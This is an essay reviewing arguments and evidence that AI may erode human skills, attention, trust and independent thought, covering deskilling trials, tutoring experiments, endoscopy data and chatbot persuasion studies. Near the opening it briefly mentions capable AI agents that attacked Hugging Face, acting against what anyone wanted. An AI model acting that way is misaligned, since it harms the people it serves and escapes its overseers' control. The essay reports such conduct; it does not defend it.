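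He concluded that the real danger was giving machines that are "basically clueless in almost all regards" authority far beyond their competence. This part of the essay has aged worst, because Sherburn found that by late 2026 models often chose the next experiment better than human experts did. Some of the worry remains, since models were still poor judges of which research project to begin. People who delegate need to know what a machine can't do well, and that may be harder to tell now that the machine is good at so much. Capable machines can also disobey. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very capable, and they used their abilities for something nobody wanted.

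People's skills may still atrophy as they rely on machines, and better machines make this problem worse. A doctor who reviews 1,000 machine diagnoses a year will see 50 mistakes if the machine is wrong 5% of the time, but only five if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. Fewer mistakes are much better for patients, but the doctor gets a tenth as much practice at recognising them and has less reason to look for them.

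People also depend on electricity, but hospitals prepare for power cuts by buying generators, not by practising life without it. They could likewise buy a second AI system as a backup for the first. That is a good answer to Dennett's fear of a shutdown, but it helps less with checking AI, because people have to judge whether an AI's answers are true. As long as people are supposed to supervise AI, they need some of the skills they have handed to it. *Deskilling* means losing an ability, or never gaining it, because a tool exercises it in one's place. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that AI can cause deskilling, though the risk depends on how people use AI, and basic mental abilities may be more resilient.

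### What is left when the tool is gone

David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, asked what happens to a person's ability when a tool is no longer there. In his essay *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (Nautilus, 2016), he borrowed the design researcher Donald Norman's idea of a *cognitive artifact*, an object that helps people remember, search or calculate. One example was the astrolabe, an instrument for identifying planets and stars, which Chaucer explained to his son in a treatise of 1391. Krakauer used the term "artificial intelligence" broadly enough that people have had it for centuries.

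He called these artifacts *complementary* if their users keep a skill after putting them away, and *competitive* if they do not.

The abacus is complementary. Each rod holds one decimal digit. When a user adds 8 to 7 on a Japanese abacus, the units rod has too few spare beads, so the user subtracts 2 there and adds 1 on the tens rod, which gives 15. The user carries out every step by hand. After enough practice, experts can do the same on an imagined abacus.

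Satellite navigation is competitive, in that it replaces the driver's own navigating. The driver enters an address, the device works out the route without showing how, and the driver follows its directions. The driver gets plenty of practice at following instructions but almost none at finding the way, and so without the device navigates no better than before buying it.

Under Krakauer's definition, an artifact is competitive if people are no better off without it than when they started. They need not have lost any existing skill, so a competitive effect is easier to show than decay. Suppose two drivers can each find 5 of 10 addresses unaided, and all 10 with help. One uses a paper map for a year, the other uses satellite navigation, and then both give up their tools. If the map reader now finds 8 addresses and the other driver still finds 5, the map was complementary and the navigation device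 competitive. If the second driver finds only 3, an existing skill has also decayed. Krakauer feared decay too, and wrote that recommendation systems sap people's ability to explore options and exercise judgement.

Krakauer said he feared "an aggressive App" more than HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He ended with the Lotus Eaters in the *Odyssey*, whose delicious fruit made the sailors who tasted it stop caring about home. The image does not quite fit his argument, because the sailors lost the wish to go home but presumably not the ability to row there. He has since extended his worry to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The podcast page *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* summarises his view that these models are a more immediate threat than the existential risks people usually discuss.

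The philosopher John Danaher found Krakauer's essay evocative but a little opaque. In an article for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he reconstructed its argument:

1. Complementary artifacts are good for people, and competitive ones are, or could be, bad.
2. People are creating more and more competitive artifacts.
3. So people are creating a world that will be, or could be, bad for them.

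Danaher mainly disputed the first premise. He thought that artifacts lie on a spectrum and that Krakauer had overlooked an important kind. Danaher thinks much better with a notepad and pen than without them. Unlike an abacus expert, he cannot replace his tools with imaginary ones, but they do not do his thinking for him either. By Krakauer's test, the notepad belongs with the navigation device because its owner is no better off once it is gone, which seems wrong.

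Danaher was also unsure whether competitive artifacts are bad in themselves or only when people rely on too many of them. He assumed the latter, because people are sometimes right to be glad that a machine has replaced them. On that assumption, the growing number of such artifacts proves little, because Krakauer did not say how many would be too many.

The deepest objection comes from Norman's own work. He argued that artifacts change what a mind needs to do. A person with a to-do list no longer searches their memory, but has to write the list, keep it somewhere and remember to look at it. Testing only their memory search would miss these new tasks. The novelist R. Scott Bakker, whom Danaher quotes, wrote that since nobody knows how AI will change the conditions in which people think, the distinction between the two kinds of artifact "possesses no reliable evaluative force". That goes too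 far. A mountain rescue team knows that its members will sometimes be without a signal, so it has good reason to care whether a navigation tool leaves them able to find their way without it. The distinction is useful for judging effects on one skill at a time, but much less useful for judging AI as a whole.

### Weaknesses before strengths

Krakauer's Lotus Eaters would fit the concerns of Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who cared more about what people want than about what they can do. As a child magician, Harris learned that a magician doesn't need to be more intelligent than the audience, only to know its blind spots. In his 2019 talk *Humane*, he used this lesson to distinguish two thresholds. One is the point where technology overwhelms human strengths, outsmarting people and taking their jobs. Harris identified this with the Singularity and said everyone was watching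 for it. He thought the world had already crossed the other, much earlier threshold, where technology overwhelms human weaknesses such as the craving for approval.

Harris had recommendation systems in mind, since ChatGPT was still three years away. His main example was YouTube. Its software records what a person watches and clicks, and builds a statistical model of that person, which Harris called a voodoo doll. It uses the model to predict which videos will keep the person watching longest, and offers those. Each new click improves the model. The software doesn't need to be good at anything else to do this.

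In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee the same year, Harris said a company could control human behaviour either by building AI that predicts people more accurately or by making people simpler and more reactive, and so easier to predict. He accused Google and Facebook of doing both. If he was right, the weakness threshold falls as technology approaches it, because the same software can steer an impatient, easily outraged public further than a calm one.

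Harris's evidence is weaker than his account of the mechanism. He reported that recommendations accounted for 70% of the time people spent on YouTube, and took this as a sign that software was colonising free will. But people also follow a good librarian's recommendations. His figures on the belief that the Earth is flat are more telling. He said on stage that material supporting it made up 20% of Google's search results, 35% of YouTube's search results and 90% of YouTube's recommendations, though he added that YouTube had since reduced the problem. His most convincing example is of someone who sits down to watch one video and comes out of a trance two hours later. That person has departed from their own plan, which is a better sign that technology has overwhelmed a human weakness than time spent watching.

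The weakness threshold is also hard to date. Casinos and tobacco advertisers exploited human weaknesses long before smartphones existed. The software Harris described was new mainly because it learned each individual's weaknesses, and did so for about two billion people at once. YouTube's software could only recommend existing videos, whereas a chatbot can write the flattering or alarming words itself and answer objections. Harris's reasoning applies to chatbots too, but researchers have had to study their persuasive power separately because his evidence doesn't extend to them.

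Harris also gave a reason to prioritize harm to human minds that does not depend on which harm comes first. He told the senators that people with short attention spans and no shared sense of truth cannot agree on how to solve the world's urgent problems, and he called the loss of the ability to make good choices "an existential outcome". "Existential" is too strong, since a distracted society might recover. But even someone who cares only about superintelligence could accept his point, because the people who have to control superintelligence will also need to concentrate and agree.

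### When machines send the signals

Bakker, a Canadian fantasy writer who once studied for a doctorate in philosophy, thinks the problem goes deeper than attention. He has argued for years on his blog, most recently in *The 'Sapir Line' and the Ongoing AI Apocalypse* (2026), that people understand one another from very little information. They cannot see into each other's brains, so they respond to cues such as a smile and trust that each cue means what it usually does.

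His favourite evidence is how little it takes to trigger these responses. In an animation that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in the 1940s, a few geometric shapes move around, and nearly everyone sees a drama between characters. In a later experiment, people in a brain scanner play a video game of catch with two players they believe are human but are actually controlled by a program. When the program stops throwing them the ball, they feel rejected, and the rejection activates brain regions that also respond to physical pain.

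Bakker argues that such simple cues worked because only other people sent them. Suppose, as an illustration, that 90% of the sympathetic messages a person receives come from someone who cares. Machines then add *b* sympathetic messages for every human one, none of them from someone who cares. The share that comes from someone who cares falls to 0.9 / (1 + *b*), which is 45% with one machine message for each human one and 9% with nine. People who keep trusting sympathetic messages will then usually be wrong, but if they stop, they will turn away real friends. Bakker imagined much larger numbers in an interview with Krašovec and Bauer, *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, where he pictured a hundred thousand chatbots for every human being within ten years.

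Labeling machine-written messages would solve much of the problem in this model, because readers could discount them. It is less clear whether real readers could do so. Eliza provoked strong emotions in many of its users, even though it only matched and rearranged their words.

Bakker calls a situation in which familiar ways of thinking seem to apply but no longer work a *crash space*. His blog post *Enlightenment How?* (2018) gives examples from schools and courts. Teachers used to call some pupils lazy. As psychologists attribute more failures to learning disabilities, blame comes to seem cruel, but nobody can say where it should stop. In court, a brain abnormality can make an offender seem less responsible and so reduce the punishment. At a parole hearing, a similar abnormality can make the offender seem likely to reoffend, so the less responsible person may spend longer in prison. Neither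 example involves AI, but Bakker thinks AI will produce crash spaces much faster, by filling social life with systems that companies design to trigger people's responses.

Bakker's worst case is the *semantic apocalypse*, a phrase he coined for his 2008 novel *Neuropath*. Crash spaces would spread until people could no longer trust one another, make choices or take responsibility in any way they would recognise. He argues that people can understand one another only while certain features of their surroundings stay the same. Scientific progress continually changes those features, so he concludes that it will make that understanding collapse.

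Bakker admitted that this argument was too simple. It requires at least one more premise, that the changes come faster than people can learn new cues. When the telephone removed faces from conversation, callers learned to manage without them. But the telephone was not designed to deceive people, and if machines imitate whatever cues people have most recently learned to trust, learning new ones may not help for long.

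In "Artificial Meaning", an essay he posted in September 2025 but believes he wrote in 2017, Bakker complained that the debate about AI "remains fixated on jobs" or on apocalyptic superintelligence. He wanted people to ask what happens when they talk to machines more than to each other. In 2018 he similarly criticised the psychologist Steven Pinker for taking pains to calm fears of the superintelligence "bogeyman" while ignoring this more immediate danger.

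Two posts from April 2026 apply the idea to recent AI. On 22 April Bakker wrote about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks. He argued that software had been usable partly because nobody could find most of its flaws. He thinks social life depends on the same kind of ignorance, because everyone has emotional triggers that others mostly cannot find. He also argued that the risk is not limited to vulnerable people. About a quarter of the prisoners freed by the Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions, had confessed, and Bakker attributed this to interrogation methods that could break anyone.

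Five days later, Bakker took up the linguist Edward Sapir's description of nonverbal communication as a code "written nowhere, known by none, and understood by all". He argued that the code works only as long as nobody can read it, a limit he called the Sapir Line, and that AI is about to read it. He concluded that any intelligence that can game unconscious social reflexes is "toxic to society, full stop".

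That claim is too strong. Salespeople and actors routinely exploit those reflexes, and so do begging dogs. The false confessions are evidence that ordinary people can break, but the interrogators held their suspects in custody and could threaten their families, and no ordinary chatbot applies that kind of pressure. Bakker also predicted on 22 April that either consumer AI would become illegal or things would "really start to fall apart". In December consumer AI is still legal, and the second outcome is too vague to check. His account of how cues lose their value is much better than his forecasts.

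### The freedom to think

In *The real long-term dangers of AI*, Bailey and Schneider think longtermists and their critics should stop fighting about Terminator scenarios and look at harm to the mind itself, including to the freedom to think. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, tend to expect that people will lose control of superintelligent AI. Their critics accuse them of helping technology companies distract regulators from problems such as data privacy. As their title implies, Bailey and Schneider consider harm to the mind a long-term danger, though existing AI could begin to cause it.

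Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, described how chatbots could narrow the range of human thought in *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025), an essay for Nautilus. A chatbot can infer a user's personality from past conversations and adapt its tone and content to it. Users with similar personalities who ask similar questions will then tend to reach similar conclusions, though each feels they reached theirs independently. They post these conclusions online, developers train the next models on those posts, and the range of ideas shrinks again. Schneider calls this *intellectual leveling*. It requires no malicious intent, and she considers the resulting "soft AI takeover" as pressing as the loss of control over superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom warn about.

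Schneider's own evidence is a stream of chat transcripts from worried users, in which she sees the same pattern. She acknowledged that readers might attribute this to confirmation bias in a small sample. The sample is also far from random. Many of the conversations were about whether chatbots are conscious, and people who have such conversations are the most likely to write to her.

A chatbot that adapts to personality could make similar people more alike and different people less alike. Suppose two groups of equal size hold opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. The total variance, a standard measure of spread, is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their averages.

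| | Averages of the two groups | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 40 and 60 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| After chatbots | 25 and 75 | 100 | 625 | 725 |

In this invented case, opinion has become much more uniform within each group but more spread out across society. Schneider worries about both uniformity and polarisation, and both can happen at once. Only uniformity should be called "leveling", however, and the two problems would call for different remedies.

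Schneider also shares the futurists' fear of losing control of AI, but thinks they are wrong to expect it from a single rogue machine. She told the writer Eric Markowitz that the risk she finds most dangerous is a "megasystem", a web of AI models that influence one another in ways nobody predicts. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she argued that AI systems will link people, cloud platforms and everyday devices into planet-sized networks that evolve goals.

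### Have people always thought with tools?

Anyone making these arguments has to account for the fact that people thought with tools long before AI. The philosopher Andy Clark wrote in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which freely mix the brain with outside resources. He thinks recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI.

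Clark and David Chalmers, who also analysed the argument for the Singularity, had earlier proposed that a mind can extend beyond the head. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes their best-known example. Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has dementia, wants to go too, and finds the address in a notebook he always uses. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. Dennett himself had once praised offloading in similar terms, writing in a passage included in *High-dimensional Metaverse Platforms and the Virtually Extended Self* that it "releases us from the limitations of our animal brains".

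The example of Otto and Inga raises a difficulty for Krakauer's argument. Otto remembers badly without his notebook, much as Inga would if part of her brain were removed. If AI becomes part of how someone thinks, there is no obvious reason to measure that person's ability without it.

But Otto wrote the notebook himself, only he changes it, and nobody earns more when he consults it for longer. A company can alter a chatbot overnight or withdraw it, and, as Harris would point out, can train it to hold its users' attention. A chatbot also contributes more than a notebook does. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for work that falls between creation that a person directs from within and ordinary extension by tools. A writer who accepts a chatbot's next sentence neither quite intended it nor merely looked it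 up. If that is right, calling AI an extension of the mind does not settle whether the resulting thoughts are the user's own.

Clark's side can also appeal to history. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom, yet hardly anyone now wishes that people had never learned to write. More recently, critics have feared that calculators would hinder arithmetic and that search engines would weaken memory, as *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* notes.

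These alarms were exaggerated but partly true. Few literate people can recite an epic. Most people who own a calculator could not multiply 1,237 by 456 in their heads, as Danaher observes, and few of them mind. The critics correctly foresaw that people would practise some skills less, but underestimated what people would do with the effort they saved. Danaher argues that writing let people spend less time remembering information and more time finding new uses for it. The people who now judge writing a success all grew up with it, but it would still be hard to find a literate person who, on reflection, would trade places with Socrates' ideal pupil.

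Danaher did not think this settled the matter. The optimistic reading of history depends on people always finding new and equally rewarding work for their minds. If machines become better than people at every kind of thinking, there may be no such work left. He suggested that people may be like flightless birds on an island that no predator has reached yet.

This is a good reason to distrust the historical pattern, but it weakens the claim that the danger comes *before* the Singularity. Machines that surpass people at every kind of thinking would be superintelligent or close to it. Until then, people would still have some kinds of thinking to do, and the historical pattern could continue. An argument that minds are at risk earlier has to rest on a smaller difference between chatbots and calculators, one that matters even while people are still better at some kinds of thinking.

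The most plausible reason is that people can use a chatbot to avoid learning many skills at once. A child with a calculator still had to learn to write an essay and follow an argument, and could use those abilities to notice when an answer made no sense, but a child who leaves all of this to a chatbot may never be able to notice. The risk depends on how children use AI. A chatbot's answer can also lead a student to reconsider an assumption or ask a better question, as in an example from *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*.

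### Which claims could researchers test?

Most of these arguments contain a prediction that an experiment could refute.

| Claim | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation makes skills atrophy | Unaided performance after months with AI, compared with a group that kept practising | Both groups do equally well |
| AI is a competitive artifact | Unaided performance before people start using AI and after they stop | They end up better than they began |
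| Technology overwhelms weaknesses | The time people planned to spend, and the time they spent, with and without personalised recommendations | Personalisation does not widen the gap |
| Machine senders wear out social cues | How well people tell sincere strangers from insincere ones after long use of chatbots | Their judgement stays as good |
| Chatbots level opinion | The spread of conclusions within and between personality types, with and without a chatbot | The spread within types does not shrink |

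The paper that lists the old alarms about calculators and search engines proposes a randomised experiment to measure how much mental effort college students make, and how well they perform, when they use generative AI. Less effort on one task would not show that a student has lost a skill. To detect atrophy, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again, preferably after months.

Effects on whole societies are much harder to test. Bakker fears that machine senders will wear down trust everywhere, including among people who never use a chatbot, and researchers have no society without chatbots to use as a comparison. They could compare regions that adopted AI at different speeds, but those regions would differ in other ways too. The semantic apocalypse is also so loosely defined that almost any trouble could count as its beginning.

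Other claims are about what is worth keeping, and measurement can inform but not settle them. Danaher's favourite example of a narrow and therefore stronger argument comes from the philosopher Evan Selinger, who thinks some activities, such as sending a message to tell someone you love them, have value because a person is consciously doing them. Researchers could find out whether recipients prefer a message written by a chatbot, and how they feel when they learn who wrote it. Even if recipients preferred the chatbot's message and did not mind, Selinger could still say the sender had given them less.

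## Does relying on AI weaken skill and learning?

In their 2026 review, Cash and colleagues distinguish losing skills from losing basic abilities, which people who worry that AI dulls the mind often confuse. People acquire and keep skills through practice. A student who lets a chatbot do the algebra may never learn algebra, and a doctor who lets software look for growths may lose the ability to spot them. The reviewers expect people who hand a task over entirely to AI to fail to learn it, or to lose the skill over time. They see much less reason to expect a decline in working memory and attention, the basic abilities that people draw on for every skill.

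People who rely on AI may also learn less. In one experiment that Cash and colleagues describe, participants read about a topic using either Google search or an AI tool, then gave advice to a friend without using any technology. Those who had used AI spent less time learning and learned less, and raters found their advice less helpful. Search users had to open several pages and put the information together themselves, whereas the AI tool did that for its users. However, the experiment covered only one session of reading, so it is weak evidence about what regular users would know after a year.

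### Mathematics practice with GPT-4

The clearest evidence on failing to learn comes from a large high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave AI tutors to randomly chosen mathematics classes at the school, but not to the others. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that nearly a thousand students took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn term of 2023.

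In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and the students worked through practice problems. They then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. The groups differed only in what they used during practice. One had textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a tool much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with two safeguards. Teachers supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

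| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| With GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| With GPT Tutor | 64 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48%, but on the exam, after the researchers took it away, its users scored 17% lower than the group that had never had it. The difference was 5.4 points, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

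Bastani and colleagues concluded that GPT Base did harm mainly because students used it as a crutch, rather than because it taught them its mistakes. When the researchers repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", the message students sent most often, it was right only 51% of the time. But on problems where its reasoning was more often wrong, students did much worse in practice and hardly any worse on the matching exam problem. If the researchers are right, the much more accurate models of 2026 would not remove the problem, and might make copying more tempting.

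Students who used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. Students who are unaware of a loss have no reason to change how they study.

Students took the exam straight after practice, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would widen over a school year or disappear after some revision. It also took place in a single school. Even so, random assignment makes it much stronger evidence than a survey of students' habits.

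### Tutors that hold back the answer

Students who used GPT Tutor avoided the harm but learned no more than those who used a textbook. Two 2026 trials of other AI tutors both found gains, though of very different sizes.

The larger gain was in Sierra Leone. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and Fab AI describe a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classes. Half the classes used Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and the rest had ordinary lessons. An outside firm wrote and gave the tests. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Dropouts are not an obvious problem, because 1,637 students took the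 final test and dropping out was unrelated to the type of class, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record such trials.

Teachers introduced each lesson, had students use Gemini in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. Students sought a direct answer in only 5% of conversations, far less often than the Turkish students with GPT Base. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the tablets and the new lesson format, and Google was testing its own product. Stronger students gained more. The benefit shrank by about 0.2 for each standard deviation a student started below average, so a student who started 1.3 standard deviations below would have gained roughly nothing.

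*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The researchers randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which often included other practice software. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy practice without AI. No group used Khan Academy without the tutor, so the trial cannot show directly what Khanmigo added.

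It may have added little because students seldom used it. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Robinson and her colleagues could not tell whether a reading tutor for younger children worked, because the children used it so little, Chalkbeat reported in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026).

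| Trial | How the AI helped | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | Answered when asked | −0.19 |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | Gave hints | About 0 |
| Sierra Leone | Asked questions in teacher-led lessons | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Gave hints, mostly unused | +0.06 to +0.08 |

Withholding the answer is not enough to make AI teach well. In Turkey it only prevented harm, and in Tennessee most students ignored the tutor. The Sierra Leone lessons also had a teacher who made students engage with the AI. Evidence from universities is also encouraging. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that an AI tutor helped in an experiment with 334 students preparing for an exam with rewards for good results. Oreopoulos and Low cite a Harvard experiment in which students learned roughly twice as much in a lesson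 with a purpose-built physics tutor as in a well-designed class. As in Turkey, the students were tested immediately afterwards.

Students might also learn less because their teachers rely on AI. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish experiment, has since followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. He told FutureEd, an education think tank, that he thought teachers were using AI to generate homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the results were not good enough.

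### A ten-year record

All these trials lasted two years or less. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an online tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT was released, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained.

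The analysis appears to be *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

This is the best evidence so far that the harm lasts beyond a single lesson. It is weaker than a randomised trial because students before and after ChatGPT's release differed in other ways, including how the pandemic had disrupted their schooling. Time records alone also cannot show which students used a chatbot. But a general loss of motivation should have reduced the time students spent on every kind of problem, so a fall in time spent on the problems AI can solve suggests that AI was the cause.

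### The Polish endoscopists

To show that people *lose* a skill, researchers need people who already have it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. During a colonoscopy the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the day. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

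Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. This is the closest we have to a direct test of Dennett's warning that experts who sensibly delegate to machines will let their own skills atrophy.

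Cash and colleagues attribute the decay of skills to lack of practice, but these doctors performed nearly as many unaided examinations after the AI arrived as before, so that can hardly be the whole cause. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment on breast screening in which doctors detected less when they *expected* help from a computer. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker may look less carefully when there is none. That would still be bad for patients, but the doctor might break this habit much faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

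The patients may also have changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The centres performed nearly twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. Age cannot explain much of the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by 29 percentage points to account for the drop, and the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The effect remained after statistical adjustment for age and sex. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou still thought other differences between the patients probably remained. She also pointed out that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they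 search for growths. Doctors may have hurried this search because they had more examinations to do.

Detection was also low in the examinations *with* AI. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% in the earlier period without AI, though that difference could be chance. This is puzzling because in randomised trials this kind of AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the unaided groups had already grown dependent on AI. Zhou considers this hard to support unless someone checks whether those doctors had used AI before. The simpler explanation is that something else, such as healthier patients or less time, made adenomas harder to find in the second period, with or without AI.

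The drop was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, and the men's drop was well within what chance could produce. The centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, which would also happen if those rates had been high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so patients may have lost less than the overall drop suggests. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect. Deskilling is a plausible explanation for the Polish data, but I don't think it is much more likely than the alternatives.

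In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment with at most 35 participants, developers who used AI wrote code faster but then took longer to understand it and find its bugs. They knew less about the code because they had not written it, though they had not lost the ability to program. Most were aware that they knew the code less well.

### Brain activity and basic abilities

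The study that made the most news, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), divided 54 people into three equal groups. Over three sessions, one group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine, and one with no tools. The researchers recorded electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and used it to estimate how strongly different areas of the brain were connected. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connections, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions, and former ChatGPT users who now wrote unaided still showed weaker connections in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues called these effects "cognitive debt".

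Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found the statistics unclear. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes, which at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 "significant" results even if ChatGPT had no effect. They corrected for this in some cases but did not explain exactly how.

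Even a reliable difference in brain activity would be hard to interpret. A person who writes less of an essay will use their brain less while writing it. Stanković and colleagues note that weaker connections could also reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy, and that quoting a sentence exactly is a poor test of understanding. The search engine group could quote its essays as well as the group with no tools, which does not fit the idea that more help always adds more cognitive debt. The fourth session comes closest to testing for a lasting effect, but it had only 18 participants, who were writing on topics they had already seen.

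None of this shows a decline in basic abilities. Cash and colleagues doubt there will be one because these abilities are so hard to change. People who practise memory exercises get better at those exercises and at little else, so a lack of training may barely lower basic abilities either. Schooling is an important exception, which the reviewers say seems to raise basic abilities modestly. A child who leaves years of schoolwork to a chatbot might miss some of that benefit, but nobody has yet followed such children long enough to find out.

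*PAUSE* describes a 2025 study by Gerlich of 666 people, in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. Heavy use may weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may also use AI most, and surveys cannot settle which explanation is right.

### Do AI tools leave no skill behind?

Not all AI tools are competitive in Krakauer's sense, which means leaving no skill behind. The classes in Sierra Leone that used Gemini learned more mathematics than those that didn't. Cash and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who treat AI's writing as an example to learn from can later write better on their own.

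GPT Base is a harder case. Its users scored 27 on the exam, but we can't tell how much of that came from practising with the chatbot, because a teacher had already covered the topic and nobody tested the students before they practised. They may have learned something from the chatbot, but less than they would have from a textbook, or they may have learned nothing, in which case GPT Base was as competitive as Krakauer's navigation device.

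Most students do not have a trained teacher guiding every conversation with an AI. At home they can open an ordinary chatbot, which will usually do the exercise if they ask. According to FutureEd, Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers. Everyday use is therefore probably closer to GPT Base than to the Sierra Leone lessons, and the average effect of AI on students is probably worse than the average result of trials with specially designed tutors.

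A study lasting years would have to test people without AI before they start using it, at intervals while they use it, and again some months after they stop. It would need beginners, experienced workers, and young children to separate the three claims, and the children would also take tests of memory and attention. Researchers would need to record what people ask the AI to do, since access to a tutor meant so little in Tennessee. They should also measure how quickly a lost skill returns with practice, because a skill that comes back in a week is a much smaller loss than one that takes years to rebuild. They should test whether people can still spot an AI's mistakes, which matters for anyone who has to oversee it.

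The hardest part would be finding a comparison group, because researchers can hardly forbid thousands of people to use chatbots for five years. They could try to persuade a random half to use AI differently, but persuasion has little effect on people's habits. Suppose that ordinary chatbot use lowers students' scores by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as in Turkey. If researchers could fully control who used chatbots, they would need about 400 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the harm. If only one student in five changed their habits, the average difference between the groups would shrink to 0.04 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 10,000 students in each group.

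## How is AI changing belief, relationships and work?

The evidence on how AI changes beliefs is much firmer than the evidence on lost skills, because researchers can easily assign people to a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot but can hardly keep them away from chatbots for five years. Friendships and mental health change too slowly for such short experiments, and researchers cannot randomly assign AI to some economies and not others.

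### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinion toward the model's side by 9.4 points on average.

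The researchers also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Using OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Sending the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
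| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

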